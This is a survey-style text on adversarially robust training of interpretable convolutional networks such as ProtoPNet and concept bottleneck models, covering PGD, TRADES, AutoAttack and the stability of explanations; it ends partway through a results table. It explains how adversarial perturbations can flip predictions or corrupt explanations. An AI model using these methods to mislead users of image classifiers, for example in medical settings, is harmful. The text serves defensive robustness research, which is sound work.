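# Adversarially robust training of interpretable-by-design convolutional networks

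## Interpretable-by-design convolutional networks and robust optimization

To classify an image, a convolutional neural network passes it through layers of learned filters, which turn the pixels into a grid of numerical features. It then computes a score for each class from those features. Such networks are accurate, but ordinary ones give users little idea why one class scored higher than the others. One remedy is to compute an explanation afterwards, such as a heat map of the pixels that most affect the score. Another is to make the network *interpretable by design*, which means that the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction.

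Convolutional networks are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, small changes to the input chosen for their effect on the output. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but a simple one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Robust optimization trains a network against such perturbations by minimizing the worst loss that any perturbation of a permitted size could cause.

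An interpretable-by-design network shares this weakness because it is still a convolutional network. An attacker can also corrupt its explanation without changing the predicted class, as ProtoPNet and the concept bottleneck model illustrate.

### ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) classifies an image by comparing patches of it with patches from training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with experiments on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

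The first part of the network, the backbone, consists of the convolutional layers of a standard network such as VGG-16, ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121, pretrained on the photo collection ImageNet, followed by two new 1×1 convolutional layers. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, the backbone outputs a 7×7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a vector $z$ of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region of the image. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes, or 2,000 for the 200 species.

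Next comes the prototype layer. It measures the squared Euclidean distance between a prototype and every cell of the grid, converts each distance into a similarity, and keeps the largest:

$$s_j(x) = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+a}$$

Here $a$ is a small positive constant. The similarity is highest, at $\log(1/a)$, when the distance is zero, and it falls towards zero as the distance grows. The 49 similarities form a map that the software can enlarge to the size of the image and overlay as a heat map, so a user can see where the match lies. Max-pooling then reduces the map to its largest value, which is the strength of the best match anywhere in the image. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447.

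A linear layer then computes one score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the similarities. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training starts with a weight of 1 between each prototype and its own class, and −0.5 between the prototype and every other class.

Training runs in three stages, which can repeat. In the first stage, stochastic gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes while the linear layer stays fixed. The loss is cross-entropy plus two terms. The cluster term pulls at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of the image's class, and the separation term pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of all other classes.

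Next, projection replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class. Each prototype is then exactly the feature vector of a region in a training image, so the user can look at that region. In the last stage, a convex optimization refits the linear layer with the rest of the network frozen. A penalty drives the negative weights towards zero, so that the final score relies less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

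Projection moves all the prototypes at once, which could in principle make the classifier much less accurate. Chen and colleagues proved that the effect is limited if the moves are small. Under their assumptions, each logit changes by at most $\Delta = m'\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, reflects how far the prototypes move. An image whose top two logits differ by at least $2\Delta$ therefore keeps its predicted class. Work on certified robustness uses similar margin arguments, but this one assumes the image is fixed, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the image.

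ProtoPNet's loss in standard accuracy was modest. On cropped bird photographs, the largest loss among the six backbones was with ResNet-152, which reached 78.0% with prototypes and 81.5% without them. VGG-16 was more accurate with prototypes, at 76.1% compared with 74.6%.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, gives three reasons for considering ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its decision layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes correspond to meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two properties but not the third, because the network measures similarity between feature vectors, while users judge similarity between images. If a perturbation too small for the user to see moves a feature vector far, the network can match a patch of wing to a prototype of a beak. ProtoPNet's explanations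 have proved fragile in this way.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) explains its prediction in words that people supply in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

where $g$ maps the image $x$ to a list of $k$ concept scores and $f$ maps those scores to the class. The class predictor $f$ never sees the image. On the bird photographs $k$ is 112, and the concepts are yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour or beak shape; $g$ is an Inception-v3 network and $f$ a single linear layer. Koh and colleagues also graded knee x-rays for arthritis with ten clinical concepts, among them bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A user can overwrite a concept score and watch the prediction change, which is impossible in a network that merely reports concepts on the side.

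Training requires images with both concept labels $c$ and class labels $y$. Let $L_C$ be the concept loss, summed over the concepts, and $L_Y$ the class loss.

In *sequential* training, $g$ learns first, from the concept labels alone. Then $g$ stays fixed and $f$ learns to predict the class from the scores that $g$ actually outputs. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimizing

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x),\,c\big)$$

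The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept loss counts in joint training. The joint model approaches an ordinary network with a narrow layer as $\lambda$ goes to zero, and the sequential model as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ on the bird dataset. They also tried *independent* training, in which $f$ learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted concepts only at test time.

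Their results on CUB, as error rates on held-out photographs, were these:

| Model | Species error | Average concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe fitted afterwards) |

Joint training looks better on both averages, but these don't show whether $g$ encodes extra information about the class in its concept scores, which the joint loss does not prevent. In the sequential and joint versions, $f$ receives real-valued scores, which can carry more information than a "yes" or "no". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a test that shrinks the bottleneck to a single concept and compares the model with an oracle that predicts the target from the true value of that concept. The joint model did far better than the oracle, so its concept score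 must have carried other information as well. The sequential and independent models performed about as well as the oracle.

This leakage matters for robustness because defending an explanation is less useful when it omits part of what drives the prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise that limits leakage, because $g$ learns without regard to the class, and avoids the mismatch that independent training creates between clean training concept labels and noisy test predictions. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) similarly credits joint training with higher class accuracy and sequential training with more robust concepts.

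The attribute labels in the bird dataset are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. For example, if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. The concept labels therefore describe the species and can be wrong about the individual photograph, which matters for any claim about explanations in these experiments.

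### Adversarial perturbations and the min-max objective

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$ that a network correctly assigns to class $y$, aiming to make the network predict a different class. The attack budget $\epsilon$ is the maximum size of $\delta$ in some norm. Most of the literature uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which the budget limits the change to each colour value of each pixel separately. A budget of 8/255, for example, lets each value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

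Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation with the highest loss for fixed weights $\theta$. The outer minimization is the training, which finds weights that keep even that loss low. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no permitted perturbation could fool the network. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it, and they differ mainly in how much computation they use.

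The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) tries once. It runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear in the pixels within the budget. The linear approximation gets worse as the budget grows.

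Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ then clips any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, all on the 0-to-255 scale. The seven steps can cover a distance of 14, enough to reach the edge of the permitted region and then move along it.

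For each batch of images, adversarial training runs the attack against the current weights and then makes an ordinary weight update on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem says that the gradient at an exact inner maximum is a valid descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because they are not smooth everywhere and attacks on them find only approximate maxima, so the case for the method is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, which suggests that one run usually finds a perturbation about as strong as any gradient-based attack could. The adversarial loss also fell steadily during training.

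On CIFAR-10, Madry et al.'s wide residual network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. At the same perturbation budget, FGSM therefore makes the network look more than ten points more robust than 20-step PGD does. Adversarial training also tends to make a network's input gradients easier for people to read.

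In the experiments, small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and assigned every image to one class, although the same networks learned well from clean images. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

### TRADES

Adversarial training as described so far updates the weights on perturbed images only, and offers no dial between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a loss with such a dial, which they named TRADES. They began by splitting the robust error, the share of images that some permitted perturbation can push into the wrong class, into two parts:

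$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error counts images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, and the boundary error counts images that it classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary.

A toy example shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into consecutive intervals of length $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. The best ordinary classifier has a natural error of zero, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of the opposite class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural and robust error of 50%, which is the lowest robust error possible here. Better training cannot remove this conflict because it comes from the data. It is less clear whether photographs present the same conflict. A person still sees the same bird after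 a change of 8/255, which suggests that an accurate and robust bird classifier is at least possible.

For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the TRADES objective is

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}$$

where $\phi$ is a smooth stand-in for counting errors. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right-hand term ignores the label and penalizes any difference between the output on the clean image and the output on its worst neighbour, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A small $\lambda$ favours robustness and a large one favours clean accuracy.

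*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the version for many classes, in which the second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With one labelled image, the loss is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

In each training step, the network first computes class probabilities for the clean image $x$. A few projected-gradient steps then search for the permitted image $x_{\text{adv}}$ whose probabilities differ most from those. The search starts slightly away from $x$ because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x$. Finally, the optimizer updates the weights using the sum of the two loss terms. In this form, a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on robustness rather than less.

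### What adversarial training costs in computation

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each step of a $K$-step PGD attack adds another such pair, so a batch needs about $K+1$ pairs. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10, which takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training. FGSM training adds one pair and roughly doubles the computation. TRADES needs about $K+2$ pairs because its final update uses both the clean and the perturbed image. Measured training times also depend on the hardware and the code.

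The same arithmetic holds for ProtoPNet and CBMs, whose extra layers are small compared with the backbone. With clean images, ProtoPNet's last stage can compute the similarity scores once and reuse them while it refits the linear layer. If that stage trains on adversarial images too, it can't reuse their scores, because the best perturbation depends on the linear layer's current weights and every attack has to go back through the backbone.

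Single-step training is attractive because it takes much less computation, and later variants work much better than the plain FGSM training that failed for Mądry and colleagues. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the single step, with 10-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 22.68% with N-FGSM and 23.78% with PGD, which takes five and a half times the computation by the count above. At 16/255 the gap was under a point (10.30% against 10.93%), but at 32/255 the N-FGSM network fell to 0.00% while the PGD network kept 4.13%. Single-step training can thus work well up to some perturbation budget and then collapse, and a test at one budget does not show where the collapse begins.

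### Attacks on the class and attacks on the explanation

The objectives above all concern the predicted class. An interpretable-by-design network also outputs prototypes or concepts as an explanation, and an explanation attack changes these while leaving the predicted class the same. This may be worse than a wrong class for a user who relies on the explanation. For example, a radiologist might see the correct arthritis grade supported by bone spurs that are not in the x-ray. She would be misled about the patient and, because the grade is correct, it would give her no reason to suspect an error.

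Training a network to keep its predicted class under perturbation does not necessarily preserve its explanation, because many explanations lead to the same class. In a ProtoPNet example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matched a head prototype with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a wing prototype with a score of 4.392. If the weights between a class and its own prototypes are all 1, a perturbation that swaps these two scores and changes no others leaves their sum, and therefore the woodpecker logit, unchanged, but the explanation now rests mainly on the wing. Because ProtoPNet max-pools similarity over patches, a perturbation can also move the heat map to another part of the picture without changing the score, if a different patch comes to match the prototype as well as the original did.

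An attacker can similarly change a CBM's concepts without changing its predicted class. With a linear $f$, the prediction stays at $y$ as long as the score of $y$ exceeds the score of every other class. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the concept scores, and together these inequalities define a region of concept vectors that all yield $y$. Adversarial training on the class loss does little to prevent changes within this region directly, because the inner maximization looks for perturbations that raise the class loss, and a perturbation can scramble the concepts while leaving that loss low. The training may still stabilize the features as a side effect, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

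Protecting the explanation does not necessarily protect the class. If all 112 concept scores stay exactly the same, the class cannot change, because $f$ has no other input. But a perturbation can shift every score slightly without moving any concept from "absent" to "present", so the explanation still counts as unchanged, while the small shifts add up in the linear layer to a different species. A ProtoPNet that shows its user only the few best-matching prototypes has the same problem, since the class also depends on the prototypes it does not show.

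Robust training therefore requires specifying which outputs to defend. For a CBM, the inner maximization can target the class loss, the concept loss or a weighted sum of the two, and each choice yields a different model. Evaluations must also specify which outputs they test, because robust accuracy by definition measures only whether the class prediction stays correct under attack.

### Why weak tests overstate robustness

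Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. When an attack finds no adversarial image within the perturbation budget, the input counts as robust, even if the attack missed one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the bound loose.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies why PGD, the usual test of robustness, can fail to find adversarial examples. PGD uses a fixed step size, and its result depends heavily on the value the tester picks. The loss also tends to level off after a few iterations, so running more steps does not guarantee a stronger attack. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to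 zero, leaving PGD without a direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which a developer might do by accident, can cause this failure without changing any prediction or making the network safer.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if it survives them all:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and then restarts from the best point so far.
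- APGD with a loss that divides the gap between the top logits by another difference of logits, so that rescaling the network has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients.

The settings are the same for every model, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly.

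Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models from recently published defenses. In all but one case it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of them. One CIFAR-10 defense fell from a reported 31.4% to 0%. APGD with the cross-entropy loss alone gave that same model a robust accuracy of 89.48%, so relying on this attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness. Robust accuracy fell much less for standard adversarial training, from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues and from 56.43% to 53.08% for TRADES.

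Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. Their findings are a reason to be cautious about any interpretable network tested only with FGSM or a short PGD run. ProtoPNet also has its own sources of weak gradients. Its backbone ends in a sigmoid, which flattens out at both ends, and its similarity formula flattens out when a patch is far from a prototype. AutoAttack would help test such a network's class predictions but not its explanations, because it counts an attack as successful only when the class changes.

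### How robust ordinary networks are now

Robust models are usually compared on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with networks trained without any defense. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the most robust of 98 models has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It applies a method called MeanSparse to a very wide residual network. Both accuracies are higher than those of the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues, which has about 87% clean accuracy and 44% robust accuracy under the same attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so stronger ones may exist outside it.

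Even so, robustness reduces clean accuracy. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%, 5.9 points more than the leading robust model. Part of such a gap comes from differences in architecture, which Bunzel tried to remove by pairing each robust model with an undefended one of the same design. Across the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, the average loss was 7.9 points. This figure is approximate because the reference accuracies come from published papers with different training recipes, but no robust model in this group matched the accuracy of its undefended counterpart.

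Robust training loses much more accuracy on harder data. On CIFAR-100, at the same budget, the leading model has 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy, and the average loss against exactly matched networks is 14 points. On ImageNet, at half the budget, the leading model has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. CUB, the usual benchmark for ProtoPNets and CBMs, has only 11,788 photographs across 200 classes that differ in small details of plumage, so the CIFAR-100 figures are probably a better guide to what a robust bird classifier can achieve than the 75% on CIFAR-10.

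## What adversarial training does to gradient-based explanations

Researchers often claim that robustness and interpretability support each other. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary convolutional networks and their input gradients. An input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of a class score, with respect to every pixel. A saliency map shows this gradient as an image, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the output most.

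A saliency map can look clear to people, be faithful to the model (it picks out the pixels that the network relies on), and be stable (a small perturbation cannot change it much). It can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an edge detector draws a clear outline of every bird without using the classifier.

### Gradients that look like the object

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary and PGD-trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The loss gradients of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the object, even though the gradients were only scaled and clipped.

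They also ran PGD with budgets far larger than in training, such as an $\ell_2$ budget of 40 instead of 1 on ImageNet photographs. Attacking an ordinary network produced images that looked like the original photograph with added noise, while attacking a robust network often produced images that a person would assign to another class. The robust network's gradient therefore pointed towards features that people also use to tell the classes apart.

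A toy model offers a possible explanation. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are weakly correlated with it, each with a mean of $+\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other. The average of the weak features predicts the label almost perfectly, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on them. But an attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ can reverse all the weak correlations at once. In this model, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

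The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its weight vector, so if robust training removes the weight on features weakly correlated with the label, those features should also disappear from the gradient. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten fives from sevens and found that robust training eliminated the weight that ordinary training gave to weakly correlated pixels. They judged the gradients of deep networks only by eye and called those experiments exploratory.

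### Measuring the resemblance

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put a number on the resemblance between an image and its saliency map. If $\Psi$ is the score of the predicted class, the *alignment* is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}$$

The alignment between an image and a gradient is the length of the image's projection onto the gradient's direction, which is large when the two have a similar pattern. A linear two-class classifier with score $\langle x,z\rangle$ has the gradient $z$ everywhere, and the distance from $x$ to its decision boundary is $|\langle x,z\rangle|/\|z\|$, which equals the alignment. So for linear classifiers, greater robustness is equivalent to greater alignment.

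The link is looser in a deep network, partly because of its bias terms. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the gap between the top logit and its nearest competitor, $\alpha^\dagger$ the alignment computed from $g^\dagger$, and $\beta^\dagger$ the part of the gap that comes from the biases. The distance to the decision boundary, estimated by treating the network as locally linear, then satisfies

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

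A network can thus be robust with little alignment if the bias term is large.

Etmann and colleagues varied the robustness of their networks with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, instead of using adversarial training. They trained 16 small networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several penalty strengths. On ImageNet the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

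Within a single ImageNet model, however, an image's robustness had no visible correlation with its alignment. A user therefore can't take a clear saliency map as a sign that a particular prediction is hard to attack.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of interpretability. The black background of an MNIST digit adds nothing to the inner product, even if the network uses the absence of ink there as evidence. Alignment also depends on how the pixels encode colour and how the data are normalized.

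### The off-manifold account

Natural photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, most of which look like static. Theorists often model this part as a low-dimensional curved surface called the data manifold. A perturbation along the manifold turns one plausible image into another, while a perturbation off it adds something no natural image contains. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) argues that robust networks have clear gradients because they are much less sensitive to perturbations off the manifold than to those along it.

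The argument starts from a first-order approximation. Add random noise $u$ with the same small variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The output $f$ changes by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, so its mean squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If the noise contains only its off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$, the mean squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$, where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the off-manifold part of the gradient. As the noise shrinks,

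$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u)-f(x))^2} \;\to\; \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

If off-manifold noise barely changes a network's output, the network's gradient must lie almost entirely along the manifold, so it resembles a change between plausible images.

Part of a natural image is also irrelevant to the label, such as the room behind a cat in a task that separates cats from dogs. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on such content. The proof assumes that the background is independent of the label. Bird photographs may break this assumption, since ducks tend to appear on water.

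The penalty in robust training applies equally to all directions, so it does not explain this pattern by itself. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the network must respond to changes along the manifold to keep the classification loss low, but responding to off-manifold noise does not help, so training can remove those responses without raising that loss. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof.

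Their experiments fit the account. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including PGD training, a gradient penalty and randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the image. They used an autoencoder to estimate the directions of the manifold, and a diffusion model, which generates images, to compute a reference gradient, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. As the weight on robustness grew, the networks became less sensitive to off-manifold noise while their sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same, and their gradients came to resemble the reference more. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and then accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients resembled the reference less. The clearest gradients therefore came from moderately robust networks.

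Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, had already found related evidence. They passed adversarial images through a generative model trained on natural images and measured how far each image was from its reconstruction. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the distance was shorter for images made to fool adversarially trained networks, and shorter still when training had used a larger perturbation budget. Both results concern whether gradients look like natural image changes, not whether they identify the pixels behind a prediction.

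### Whether the clearer gradients are more faithful

Kim and colleagues point out that sharp saliency maps can mislead. Guided backpropagation, an older method, produces crisp maps, but later analysis showed that it partly reconstructs the input regardless of the network's prediction.

Kim and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness by removing pixels. In the ROAR test (remove and retrain), they used the gradient to rank the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image, replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with a constant, and trained a new network on the modified images. The more accuracy falls, the better the ranking. The KAR test (keep and retrain) replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so accuracy should fall little if the ranking is good. They averaged the results of three new networks at each fraction and subtracted the score of a random ranking.

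The gradients came from small networks, which reached a test accuracy of 73.6% after ordinary training. Kim and colleagues adversarially trained others with $\ell_2$ budgets up to 1.6 in steps of 0.08, on pixels scaled to between −1 and 1, and trained a similar series under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Faithfulness rose strongly with the training budget on both tests, except for the plain gradients of $\ell_2$-trained networks on KAR. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave better scores than using the gradient alone.

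Larger budgets also lowered clean accuracy. With the same exception, Kim and colleagues found that faithfulness fell almost monotonically as test accuracy rose. Developers who use adversarial training to get better saliency maps should therefore expect a less accurate classifier. Training under $\ell_2$ gave smooth gradients that better identified the important pixels, while training under $\ell_\infty$ gave sparse gradients that better identified the unimportant ones.

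One weakness of these tests is that they measure the accuracy of a retrained network instead of the network being explained. ROAR gives a high score to a ranking that finds pixels useful to any network on CIFAR-10, and the original network could have used different ones. The steady gain with larger budgets seems at odds with the decline that Srinivas and colleagues saw in very robust networks. But the two groups measured different properties, and Kim and colleagues may not have trained with budgets large enough to reach the decline.

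### Training the explanation to stay still

If robust training improves explanations, training for stable explanations might also improve robustness. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with class activation maps (CAMs). CAMs suit networks that average each final feature map over the image and compute each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. The CAM for a class is the sum of the maps themselves, with the same weights. It shows where the evidence for the class lies, and its values add up to the class score.

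That property links the map to the prediction. Suppose an attack changes the prediction from $y$ to $y'$. The score of $y'$ must then overtake the score of $y$, and a sum cannot change by more than the total absolute change in its terms. Writing $I(x,c)$ for the map of class $c$ and $f_c$ for its score,

$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

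An attack on a confident prediction must therefore greatly change at least one of the two maps. Earlier work found it easy to fool a classifier while leaving its explanation unchanged, but that work compared the maps of only one class.

Boopathy and colleagues turned the left-hand side into a training penalty. A defender does not know which class an attacker will aim at, so the penalty $\tilde D$ weights the map changes of all the wrong classes by their softmax probabilities on the perturbed image. The full objective is

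$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\gamma\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\tilde D(x,x+\delta)\Big]$$

with $\gamma=0.01$. The classification loss $L$ uses clean images only. They call this method Int. A variant, Int2, searches for the perturbation that most increases the classification loss and then penalizes the map change that it causes.

By the count used earlier for TRADES, Int needs about $K+2$ forward and backward pairs for a $K$-step search, one more than PGD training, because the maps take little computation once the network has computed the features. Training that instead stabilizes integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, took at least four times as long per epoch as Int on MNIST.

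On CIFAR-10, with a training budget of 8/255, the accuracies under 200-step PGD were as follows:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| PGD | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| TRADES | 76.5% | 46.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| Int | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Int2 | 69.0% | 46.5% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Int2 with adversarial loss | 68.0% | 48.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% |

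Int did no better than PGD training at 4/255 but ten points better at 8/255. A version that penalized only the true class's map reached just 6.5% at 8/255, which supports the argument for including the other classes.

The gain may not hold against a stronger baseline. Each figure comes from 200 test images, so its standard error is about three points. The PGD-trained network's 17.0% accuracy under attack is also far below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a 20-step attack at the same budget. Boopathy and colleagues used a much narrower network and raised the training budget gradually, reaching 8/255 only at the end. On MNIST, PGD training did better than Int at the budget used in training (89.0% against 79.0%), and Int led only at larger budgets. On the reduced ImageNet, Int's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than that of PGD training.

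The stability results are more directly relevant to explanation attacks. Boopathy and colleagues searched for perturbations that change the CAM as much as possible while keeping the predicted class. They then measured the rank correlation between the map's values before and after, which equals 1 when their order is unchanged. On the reduced ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, the correlation was 0.673 for the ordinary network, 0.884 after PGD training and 0.952 after Int2. PGD training achieved about three quarters of Int2's improvement even though its loss contains no term for the map.

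This side effect can be fragile. On MNIST, PGD training with a budget of 0.3 raised the correlation from −0.085 to 0.857 when tested at the same budget. When tested at 0.35, the correlation fell to 0.467, compared with 0.612 for Int2.

### Smoothing the features and supervising the map

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, look at stability through curvature. For a one-layer model $f(x)=H(\langle w,x\rangle)$, they show that the gradient changes by at most

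$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le \sup_z|H''(z)|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

Saliency maps are thus stable when the score function has low curvature. Bhusal and colleagues try to reduce the curvature of deep networks by adding a smoothing block to adversarial training. The block blurs each feature map with a fixed Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with a learned 1×1 convolution, and adds the result to the original features. They place it after the first convolutional or residual block, so PGD attacks the smoothed network during training.

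On CIFAR-10 they obtained these results, with the explanation scores computed for plain gradients on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sparsity (higher is better) | Output stability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
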